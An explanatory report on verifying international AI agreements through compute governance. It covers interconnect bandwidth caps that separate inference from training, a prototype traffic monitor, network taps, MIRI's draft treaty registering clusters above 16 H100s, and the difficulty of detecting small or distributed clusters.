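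One of the few public numbers comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. Its model Composer 2.5, from May 2026, is built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta) and *Model Drop* (Handy AI, 2026) both report that about 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's own additional training. That share probably includes more than reinforcement learning. For the previous version, Cursor continued the pretraining on code before using reinforcement learning, as Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The 85% is therefore best read as an upper limit for reinforcement learning.

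Other developers use much less reinforcement learning. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that most of the cluster time went into pretraining and that the reinforcement learning stage was short. Both stages ran on the same 2,048 chips.

Reinforcement learning's share of computation also depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. If a developer devoted half of its computation to reinforcement learning and four-fifths of that to generating rollouts, 40% of the total would need no fast links between replicas. The figure for the largest companies is unknown.

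### Purpose and traffic

"Training" and "inference" describe the purpose of a computation, which is either to improve a model or to answer a user. A network observer sees only how much data moves, in which direction and how often. Purpose and traffic used to be linked closely enough that heavy, constant traffic between groups of chips suggested training. INTELLECT-2's generators were used for training, but their traffic consisted of requests and answers, apart from regular downloads of new weights.

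The table compares the main transfers over one site's outside connection. The last column averages them over time, excluding the text of requests, answers and rollouts. The compressed case applies the 130-fold reduction to INTELLECT-2's weights.

| Work at the site | Purpose | Main transfer | Direction | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one pod in standard pretraining | Training | 810 GB every 6 seconds | In and out | 1 million Mb/s |
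| INTELLECT-1, one replica | Training | 10 GB every 45 minutes | In and out | 30 Mb/s |
| INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts | Training | 64 GB every 22 minutes | In | 390 Mb/s |
| The same with compressed updates | Training | 0.5 GB every 22 minutes | In | 3 Mb/s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, public service with monthly updates | Inference | 810 GB a month | In | 2.5 Mb/s |

The models differ in size, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the rates in the bottom two rows are close, despite the rows' different purposes. An observer would learn more from the timing than from the amount, because a public service has little reason to change its weights every 22 minutes.

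Inference can also produce as much traffic as training. One of DeepSeek's prefill nodes sends about 5 GB of key-value cache per second to the decoding chips, over 100 times the average rate of a site downloading INTELLECT-2's full weights. A network cap between the prefill and decoding chips would slow that service down, but it would let compressed updates for reinforcement learning through.

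## A network speed limit that permits inference and blocks training

An agreement could also use the difference in traffic by capping the data rate between each group of chips, or pod, and everything else. This interconnect limit would leave the links inside each pod at full speed. The operator could still serve users from every pod, but pods trying to train one model together would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Inspectors would only check the speed of the links, so they wouldn't need to see the weights or the users' text.

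### From fixed sets to slow links

Gabriel Kulp of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues proposed an early version, the "fixed set", in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that each chip in a fixed set may exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. The chips check for unauthorized additions or altered software and stop working if they find any. The paper also describes a looser "adjustable cap", under which every chip has a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many others it can connect to. A regulator could raise or lower that limit later.

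Repairs are a problem for a fixed set of chips. Meta's cluster had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have one every 16 or 17 days. Not every interruption requires a new chip, but a pod that accepts no replacements would gradually shrink. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an operator could replace broken chips without creating a way around the limit.

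Scher and Thiergart propose putting the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, so that it also works for chips already in use. The equipment would have a physical switch with two positions, one for normal speeds of around 400 Gb/s and one for about 1 Mb/s. Ordinary Ethernet cables can't serve as the limit because they usually carry at least 1 Gb/s. Inspectors would visit at random, and cameras would watch the switches between visits. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the equipment would take less than two years to develop.

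Operators can also remove such equipment easily. This is convenient if the parties later agree that a large training run is safe, but it also lets a country that leaves the agreement restore its fast links. A limit inside the chips would be harder to undo.

### Where the 125 KB/s comes from

Scher and Thiergart's example is a pod of 128 H100s with Llama 3.1 405B. The pod takes in 85 KB/s of text for inference and exchanges 131 GB/s in each direction for standard training. A cap just below 131 GB/s would not stop low-communication training, so they start from the 13.1 MB/s that the pod would need if it synchronized 100 times less often and compressed each exchange a hundredfold, to 8.1 GB. They want the cap to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, and they suggest 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. Each exchange would then take

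8.1 GB ÷ 125 KB per second = 64,800 seconds = 18 hours

The pods would compute for about ten minutes, or 100 steps, and spend the rest of the 18 hours waiting. Meta's 67 days of training would take about 19 years. A single pod would need about 23 years for the same computation, so 128 pods under the cap would be only slightly faster than one.

Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism, in which the pods pass on activations instead of gradients. Even if a model represented each token by only 5,000 numbers between layers, a 125 KB/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100 would raise that to 1,250 tokens a second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

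The cap doesn't restrict training inside one pod. At the speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s perform about 4.4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, nearly as many as training Covenant-72B required. The cap can therefore stop only training runs that are too large for a single pod, and the agreement has to specify how large a pod may be.

The suggested cap is about 100 times lower than the rate for low-communication training but only 1.5 times higher than the rate for inference. A modest increase in the speed of inference would push it over the cap.

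### An exception for loading weights

At 125 KB/s, a pod would need 75 days to load the weights of Llama 3.1 405B before it could serve anyone. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would arrive in about 16 seconds.

The exception for loading new weights needs its own rules, because a set of gradients is as large as the weights. The direction of traffic helps distinguish them, since weights only travel into the pod, while a pod that trains with others also has to send data out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, propose that inspectors could judge total traffic over a longer period or permit rare bursts. Inspectors could also require new weights to pass through a server they trust, which would check that the model is approved before sending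 it on. That server would give inspectors the most control, but the operator would have to let it handle the weights.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on real hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the nodes.

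Under the proposed procedure, the operator and the inspector first agree on a limit. The operator then installs the inspector's monitoring program on every node, and the inspector checks the readings. In the prototype, the program reported network traffic every 15 seconds. One alarm went off when traffic stayed above 1 MB/s, and another went off when more than 2 GB crossed the link within an hour.

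| Work | Model | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Llama 3.1 8B | Usually none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images of 1024 × 1024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |

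Standard training thus produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Generating videos produced less traffic than generating images because each video took the chips much longer to make. Loading the model was the only compliant activity that exceeded 1 MB/s.

The DiLoCo run was an attempt to get under the limit. The nodes trained separately for 500 steps at a time, which reduced the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the spikes still set off the alarm. The average rate must have been too high as well. At 2 GB/s, the standard run's 10 TB took about 83 minutes, and 100 GB spread over the same time comes to 20 MB/s. If the link had been physically limited to 1 MB/s, the DiLoCo run's transfers would have taken 28 hours and the standard run's 116 days.

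But this was a fairly easy case, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a basic version of DiLoCo. With the compression that Scher and Thiergart allow for, the average could have fallen below 1 MB/s. The test shows that the limit catches a simple attempt at low-communication training, but not whether it would catch the best current methods.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that generating images and videos stays within the limit, but this may not hold for larger pods. The 700 KB/s came from at most four chips handling one request every two seconds. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would need about 22 MB/s at peak, more than the 13.1 MB/s needed for low-communication training. Better image compression would reduce the bandwidth needed. Otherwise, an agreement might have to restrict many pods to text, or let models take in images but not produce them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

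### A cap has to follow throughput

For text, the lowest cap that doesn't slow inference is

number of chips × tokens per second per chip × bytes per token

Sarbakysh and Moskvin apply this to a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1. They assume 10,000 tokens a second per chip, about the most that current hardware achieves, and two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second

This is more than the 1 MB/s limit in their own experiment and more than eleven times Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s. It also exceeds the default range that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend, 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s). They would let an operator negotiate a higher limit for an unusual service, but a rack of 72 chips serving a well-known model is not unusual.

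The limits are hard to compare directly because they apply to groups of different sizes. The prototype limited a two-chip node to 1 MB/s, or 500 KB/s per chip. Scher and Thiergart's cap allows about 1 KB/s per chip. The 72-chip group needs 20 KB/s per chip, which is 1/25 of the prototype's limit and about 20 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Most of the increase since Scher and Thiergart's calculation comes from faster inference. They assumed about 310 input tokens a second per chip, based on Meta's tests with Llama 3.1 405B.

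The next table compares both caps with cases from earlier sections. The inference figures cover only the text. The INTELLECT-2 figure covers only the new weights that a site downloads, assuming the 130-fold compression that Miahi and Belilovsky achieved on another model.

| Work | Average rate | Fits under 125 KB/s | Fits under 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, inference on 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | Yes | Yes |
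| DeepSeek-V3, prefill on one node of 8 H800s | 150 KB/s | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prefill scaled to 128 AMD dies | 350 KB/s | No | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts for training | 380 KB/s | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, inference on 72 chips | 1.4 MB/s | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | No | No |

Raising the cap to fit the 72-chip group would make it less effective at blocking training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a 10-second training step, so standard training with DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB of gradients needs about 134 GB/s in each direction. If low-communication methods reduced that by a factor of 10,000, as Scher and Thiergart assume, training would need 13.4 MB/s. A cap of 1.44 MB/s would then make training about 9 times slower instead of 100 times. A 67-day run would take about 20 months, which a determined government might accept.

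The figures for both training and inference are uncertain. Nobody has demonstrated a 10,000-fold reduction on a large model. Covenant-72B came closest, combining 30 local steps with 146-fold compression for a reduction of about 4,400-fold. Scher and Thiergart expect that text can be compressed to less than one bit per token. If so, the 72-chip group would need under 90 KB/s for inference, and a cap could again slow training more than a hundredfold. But operators would have to compress all text before it crossed the limited link.

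AI services now often send each output token to the user separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). In the Llama example, 128 chips write about 8,000 tokens a second, so formatted output would total 1.6 MB/s, nearly 13 times the 125 KB/s cap. The operator could avoid this by adding the formatting outside the pod, but inspectors would still have to specify where on the network they measure.

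Scher and Thiergart would prefer separate caps for data entering and leaving, matched to each pod's declared work. A pod that mainly generates long answers could operate with a very low cap on its output. The inspector would then need a reliable figure for the pod's speed, and the operator would have a reason to overstate it. The caps would also have to change with new chips, models and inference software.

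### Training that a cap may not stop

Critics of interconnect limits point to progress in low-communication training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites work from Google DeepMind that cut traffic by a factor of about 100, and calls the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". Scher and Thiergart's cap already allows for a reduction by a factor of 10,000, so that result alone does not defeat it. But the objection gets stronger whenever faster inference forces inspectors to raise the cap.

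Reinforcement learning is a more immediate difficulty, because most of it is inference. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that their limit might not slow training much if developers came to use most of their computation to generate training material. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning as a weakness and did not test it. In the table, INTELLECT-2's traffic falls between that of two ordinary inference services, so no single cap could permit both services and block the training.

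The cap would affect larger models more. If the weight updates of Llama 3.1 405B also shrank by a factor of 130, each would be 6.2 GB. Sending one would take 1.7 hours at 1 MB/s and 14 hours at 125 KB/s. Prime Intellect tested weights that were up to four steps out of date, or about an hour and a half at INTELLECT-2's pace. A strict cap might therefore make reinforcement learning on a very large model noticeably worse, but no one has measured by how much.

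Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of weights. Its gradients are therefore small, and pods have much less to exchange. LoRA usually adapts a finished model rather than producing a new one. How much capability a developer could add this way under a cap is an open question.

A cap can also block work that an agreement means to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant share of their chips for experiments, whose traffic may not resemble that of a finished training run or a public service. Some customers use AI chips for other purposes, such as weather simulation. Inspectors would have to exempt the chips used for such work and check them another way.

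### Trusting the measurement

The prototype's readings came from software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could falsify its reports, and a government even more easily. It also covered only the connections they were using, and its 15-second intervals were too long to show short bursts reliably. They suggest companies could use it to build confidence within one country, but say it isn't ready for production use.

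The paper lists further limits on what its experiment can prove. The experiment used four chips, far fewer than a commercial service uses, and models small enough to run on one or two. The links inside each node were about 20 times slower than those in a typical training cluster. The tests left out common techniques such as key-value caching across requests, and frontier companies' inference might produce more traffic than these examples did.

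Enforcing the limit in hardware would make it harder to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a parallel project by the company Amodo, which built a prototype that uses a separate network processor to limit each server tray's bandwidth. Inspectors would still have to check that the pod has no other connection, which is why Scher and Thiergart would shield pods against radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to join supposedly separate clusters, whereas defeating some other controls would require tampering with every chip.

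### Recording the traffic

Network taps take more work than a cap but can show much more. A tap copies the data on a link so that an inspector can check what the chips were computing. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving a data center. The inspector receives only the fingerprints. Later, the inspector picks some at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and compares the results. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with a probability of

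1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

A cap cannot distinguish between two models that produce the same amount of traffic, but this kind of check can. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists uses such as telling inference from training and confirming that a company runs only approved models. However, taps are further from being ready than caps. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, although they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. The device would sit at the edge of the data center, so it could make the results of hidden work harder to take out of the building but would not directly prevent the work. Taps on the much faster links between chips raise further problems, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for a demonstration on inference alone as a first step.

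According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), checks on data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, special hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. Progress is uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a status review by Amodo found that work on physical audits and on making sure taps are correctly installed was not on track. Simple traffic monitors could be in use much sooner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team would need only a couple of person-weeks to deploy them.

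### Chips that inspectors don't know about

Caps and taps work only on chips that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared chips outside the scope of their design. Scher and Thiergart treat finding the chips as a separate task that has to come first, and they prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers. Suppose a country had as many H100s as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, declared 90% of them, and accepted the 125 KB/s cap on every declared pod. The remaining 1,600 or so chips, on an ordinary fast network in an uninspected building, could complete the same training run in less than two years.

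## A proposed treaty that registers every cluster above 16 H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that begins with a search for undeclared chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would find, register and monitor almost every large group of AI chips in the world. Companies could keep running existing models, but no one could train a much more capable one.

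The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations counted in earlier sections, and bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would have reached the limit with less than 3% of its training done. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, would also have exceeded the limit. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, at 6 × 10²² and 4.8 × 10²³, would have needed approval.

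Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level of 2025's leading models because no one can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous and better methods keep making small training runs more capable. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The treaty can't stop people from running these models, so it limits how much they can change them. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the definitions don't specify whether generating rollouts does. In INTELLECT-2, rollouts took about four-fifths of the computation.

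### What counts as a cluster

Each country must register its "covered chip clusters". In the original version, a covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s that meets at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or the chips are networked to work together. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would qualify. Other chips count in proportion to their speed, with one H100 defined as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

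The number 16 fits the training limits. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and Scher and colleagues assume that it reaches half of its maximum speed in practice, which brings the rate back to 989 trillion. A group of 16 then needs

16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner of an unregistered group could therefore train a small model in a week but would need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute. The two-year estimate assumes very efficient training. At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta got from each H100, it would take about five years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would have to register.

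Under the clause on location, inspectors who find 24 H100s in a building don't have to prove that the owner has connected them, and the owner can't avoid registration by disconnecting them before a visit.

The 25 Gbit/s clause covers chips in different places. Almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast, while AI clusters use much faster links, so the clause should catch conventional training without affecting ordinary people. It is much less effective against low-communication training. One replica of INTELLECT-1 exchanged an average of about 30 Mbit/s, around 800 times less than 25 Gbit/s.

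The clause on working together covers such training at any speed. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents, and they would have counted as one cluster. But applying the clause requires knowing what the chips are doing, which is hard to tell from outside. The clause also leaves open whether a public service counts as one cluster when it divides its users' requests among many small sites.

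Countries would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each country would have to update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing, possibly with the help of an interconnect limit.

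### Finding a large site

The methods for finding undeclared clusters work best on the large sites that frontier training has normally needed. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually covers a lot of land and has electrical substations that satellites can photograph. Its waste heat shows up in thermal images.

A data center's electricity use is harder to hide than its building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW for each chip and its share of the other equipment. At that rate, Meta's 16,384 chips would have drawn about 20 MW, and a site with 100,000 would draw 120 MW. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites a forecast that frontier training will need 5 GW data centers by 2030. Each would use about as much power as New York City, enough for more than 4 million H100s.

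Sites this large need big transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. Power use alone doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips, because some factories use just as much. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure it hasn't become a data center.

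Cooling is a weaker clue. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which could distinguish an AI site from an ordinary data center. But some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide the difference fairly easily.

Construction and chip purchases leave evidence even when a site can't be identified from above. Inspectors could interview the builders, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers that a large data center needs. Sales records should show who bought the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them, so the records of a few companies cover much of the market. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips from someone who kept records. But the records have large gaps. The same draft estimates that smugglers have already brought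 between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China also has a growing chip industry, and other countries would have to rely on China for its sales figures.

### Smaller clusters

Scher and colleagues rate each method for clusters of different sizes. The table gives their ratings for international inspectors, their estimate of how long a cluster would take to reach the ban, and their target date for registering it. The power figures assume 1.2 kW per chip.

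| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 1 day | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 120 kW | 4 months | Not useful | Not useful | Day 100 |
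| 16 | 19 kW | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Year 2 |

The treaty's threshold is far below the size at which remote detection stops working. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 18 American homes. Inspectors have to rely on sales records, informants and the honesty of owners to find clusters this small. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may be quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

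Scher and Thiergart thought a government could probably hide even a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. The cluster's 6 MW would not stand out, since a 2023 estimate counted about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, and there are probably more now. Most of these data centers did work other than AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use in 2024. The amount of computation chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that trend has held since 2024, the same computing capacity now needs only about 2.3 MW.

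The dates in the table also conflict with the treaty's deadline. The main text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to the appendix on detection, finding the smallest ones is expected to take two years. In that time, a group of 16 chips could reach the ban's threshold.

Most AI chips are in a few very large sites, so the coalition could register the majority of them almost immediately. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, however small their share of the total.

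Better training methods would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capability, the coalition would have to lower its threshold at the same rate:

16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 chips after one year

16 ÷ 9 ≈ 2 chips after two years

16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 chips after three years

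The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on decentralized training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities. Much of the research behind INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would probably need permission or become illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial but argue that the treaty would otherwise have to cover consumer computers.

### The memory limit of April 2026

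In April 2026, MIRI added a memory threshold to the treaty's definition of a covered cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original version of the treaty forbade training spread over many small sites but gave inspectors little chance of enforcing this. If they found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The new definition also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips compute slowly.

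Memory matters because each site in data-parallel training has to hold a full copy of the model, and a limit on speed alone doesn't restrict memory well. Under the original definition, a small site with Nvidia's H20 chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed, could have had far more memory than 16 H100s.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters. The developer would also need five times as many sites, because each could hold fewer chips. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs that no one has attempted.

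Under the new memory limit, some common servers would have to register on their own, such as one with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which has 2,304 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and stays below both limits, although it can run a complete copy of DeepSeek-V3. A hobbyist would need 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each to exceed the memory limit.

MIRI describes the change as closing the loophole, but a government that badly wanted a forbidden model could probably afford to pay twice as much. The larger number of sites is a better safeguard, because each one is another chance of discovery. Suppose that every site has an independent 0.1% chance of exposure. The chance that inspectors learn of at least one is then

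1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% with 100 sites

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995% with 10,000 sites

Real sites wouldn't be fully independent, since a government could protect all of them in the same way. A run only slightly above the ban's threshold would also be harder to discover than a frontier run, because it would need far fewer sites.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) reports simulations suggesting that developers could split large training runs among sites below the proposed thresholds, though at sharply rising cost. He considers existing technical countermeasures insufficient on their own. He recommends thresholds for both memory and computing capacity and a registry that tracks chips, combined with ordinary investigation. He also lists forensic accounting, which could reveal disguised purchases.

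Whistleblowers may be the most important part of this combination. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. Any of these technicians could report the network, and the treaty would protect and reward them. The United States and China could also demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. National intelligence agencies would continue their own searches. Rahman argues that together these methods would make it possible to monitor distributed training again, but warns that the enforcement gap is growing as research continues.

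### How many owners have enough chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic about detection. It calls the assumption that frontier training needs visible clusters "increasingly fragile" and warns that the assumption could fail within a decade if distributed training continues to improve. It compares the problem to money laundering, in which criminals split a large sum into deposits too small for banks to report. It also cites the critic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computer networks in general, which he considers unrealistic at best.

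Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think such fears are exaggerated. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track these companies' chip purchases however many buildings the chips were divided among. Cloud providers also already know which customers rent large amounts of capacity. If the providers shared this information, a customer couldn't avoid attention by splitting a job among them.

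This is a good answer for frontier training by private companies, but the treaty's ban starts much lower. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months and would have cost roughly $3 million at mid-2025 prices. Many companies and universities can afford that, so there would be far more than a dozen owners to watch. The argument also assumes that the government wants to monitor its companies. If the government is running the secret project, it can take chips from those companies and omit the chips from the records it shows to other countries.

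Transformer also reports the view that distributed training would require conspicuous fiber cables between sites. The standard method would need these cables, but low-communication training would not. The article warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could weaken its conclusion.

### Agreements in force

None of the agreements the United States and China had announced by the end of November 2026 appears to include a register of clusters or inspections of data centers. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected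 the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release and keeping them under human control. The governments had also agreed to create a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

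Some existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, set thresholds for AI training. They place duties on companies but don't give rival governments the right to inspect each other's data centers.

The talks between the United States and China resemble the first steps of MIRI's plan, confidence-building and voluntary disclosure, which come before the training ban and chip register. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the full treaty. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration had just tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Such controls can help the United States track chips abroad, but they give China no way to check what American companies are training. Trump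 and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

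## What a limit on inference would have to detect

MIRI's treaty would restrict training but let companies keep running the models they already have. Scher and Thiergart warn that the danger could at some point come from existing models, in which case an agreement would have to limit inference. It could limit how much inference a country runs or forbid the country to run certain models.

Missing a few chips matters much less under a limit on a country's total inference than under a ban on a particular model. If inspectors overlook 1% of the country's chips, their estimate of its total inference is off by about 1%, but a single overlooked replica of a banned model is a violation.

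### The same chips at one site and at a thousand

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s in one data center and serves DeepSeek-V3 from all of them. DeepSeek's own service used an average of 1,814 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed, to write 168 billion tokens a day. At that rate per chip, the data center would write

168 billion tokens ÷ 1,814 chips × 100,000 chips ≈ 9.3 trillion tokens per day

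Now the country moves the chips to 1,000 sites with 100 at each. A hundred H100s can hold several replicas of the model, so every site can answer requests on its own. The country loses only efficiency, and that loss ranged from almost nothing to about half in the deployments described earlier. The traffic in the table has DeepSeek's ratio of input to output. The last row gives the ratings from MIRI's treaty draft.

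| | One site | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 100 |
| Power per site | 120 MW | 120 kW |
| Text traffic per site | 8,400 Mb/s | 8.4 Mb/s |
| Output of all sites per day | 9.3 trillion tokens | 4.6 to 9.3 trillion tokens |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Very useful | Not useful |

Even the lowest output in the table is about 28 times what DeepSeek's service produced. The country still uses 120 MW in total, but each site draws only about as much power as 110 American homes.

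Training would probably lose more efficiency than inference if it were split among sites. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training with 1,000 replicas at separate sites would need almost four times as much computation as training in a single cluster. Scher and Thiergart considered a milder split, in which a state hides a training run by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. They thought a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford a 30% increase in cost.

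### A full replica below the treaty's thresholds

All 1,000 sites would still have to register under MIRI's treaty, because each has more than 16 H100s. But a country can also run DeepSeek-V3 on single servers with eight H200s, which stay below both of the treaty's limits.

In the test described earlier, such a server generated about 9,400 tokens a second, or 810 million a day. Just over 200 of these servers could match DeepSeek's service if the full model ran as fast as the lighter versions in that test. The treaty's clause on chips that work together would be hard to apply, because servers that never exchange data leave little evidence that they are part of the same service.

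Other models fit below the memory limit too:

| Model | Memory for the weights | Left below 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits | 671 GB | 609 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits | 810 GB | 470 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly at 4 bits | At least 800 GB | At most 480 GB |
| INTELLECT-2 at 16 bits | 64 GB | 1,216 GB |

MIRI chose the limit with training in mind. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chips also have to hold gradients and other intermediate data. A limit that hinders training a large model can therefore leave plenty of memory for running one.

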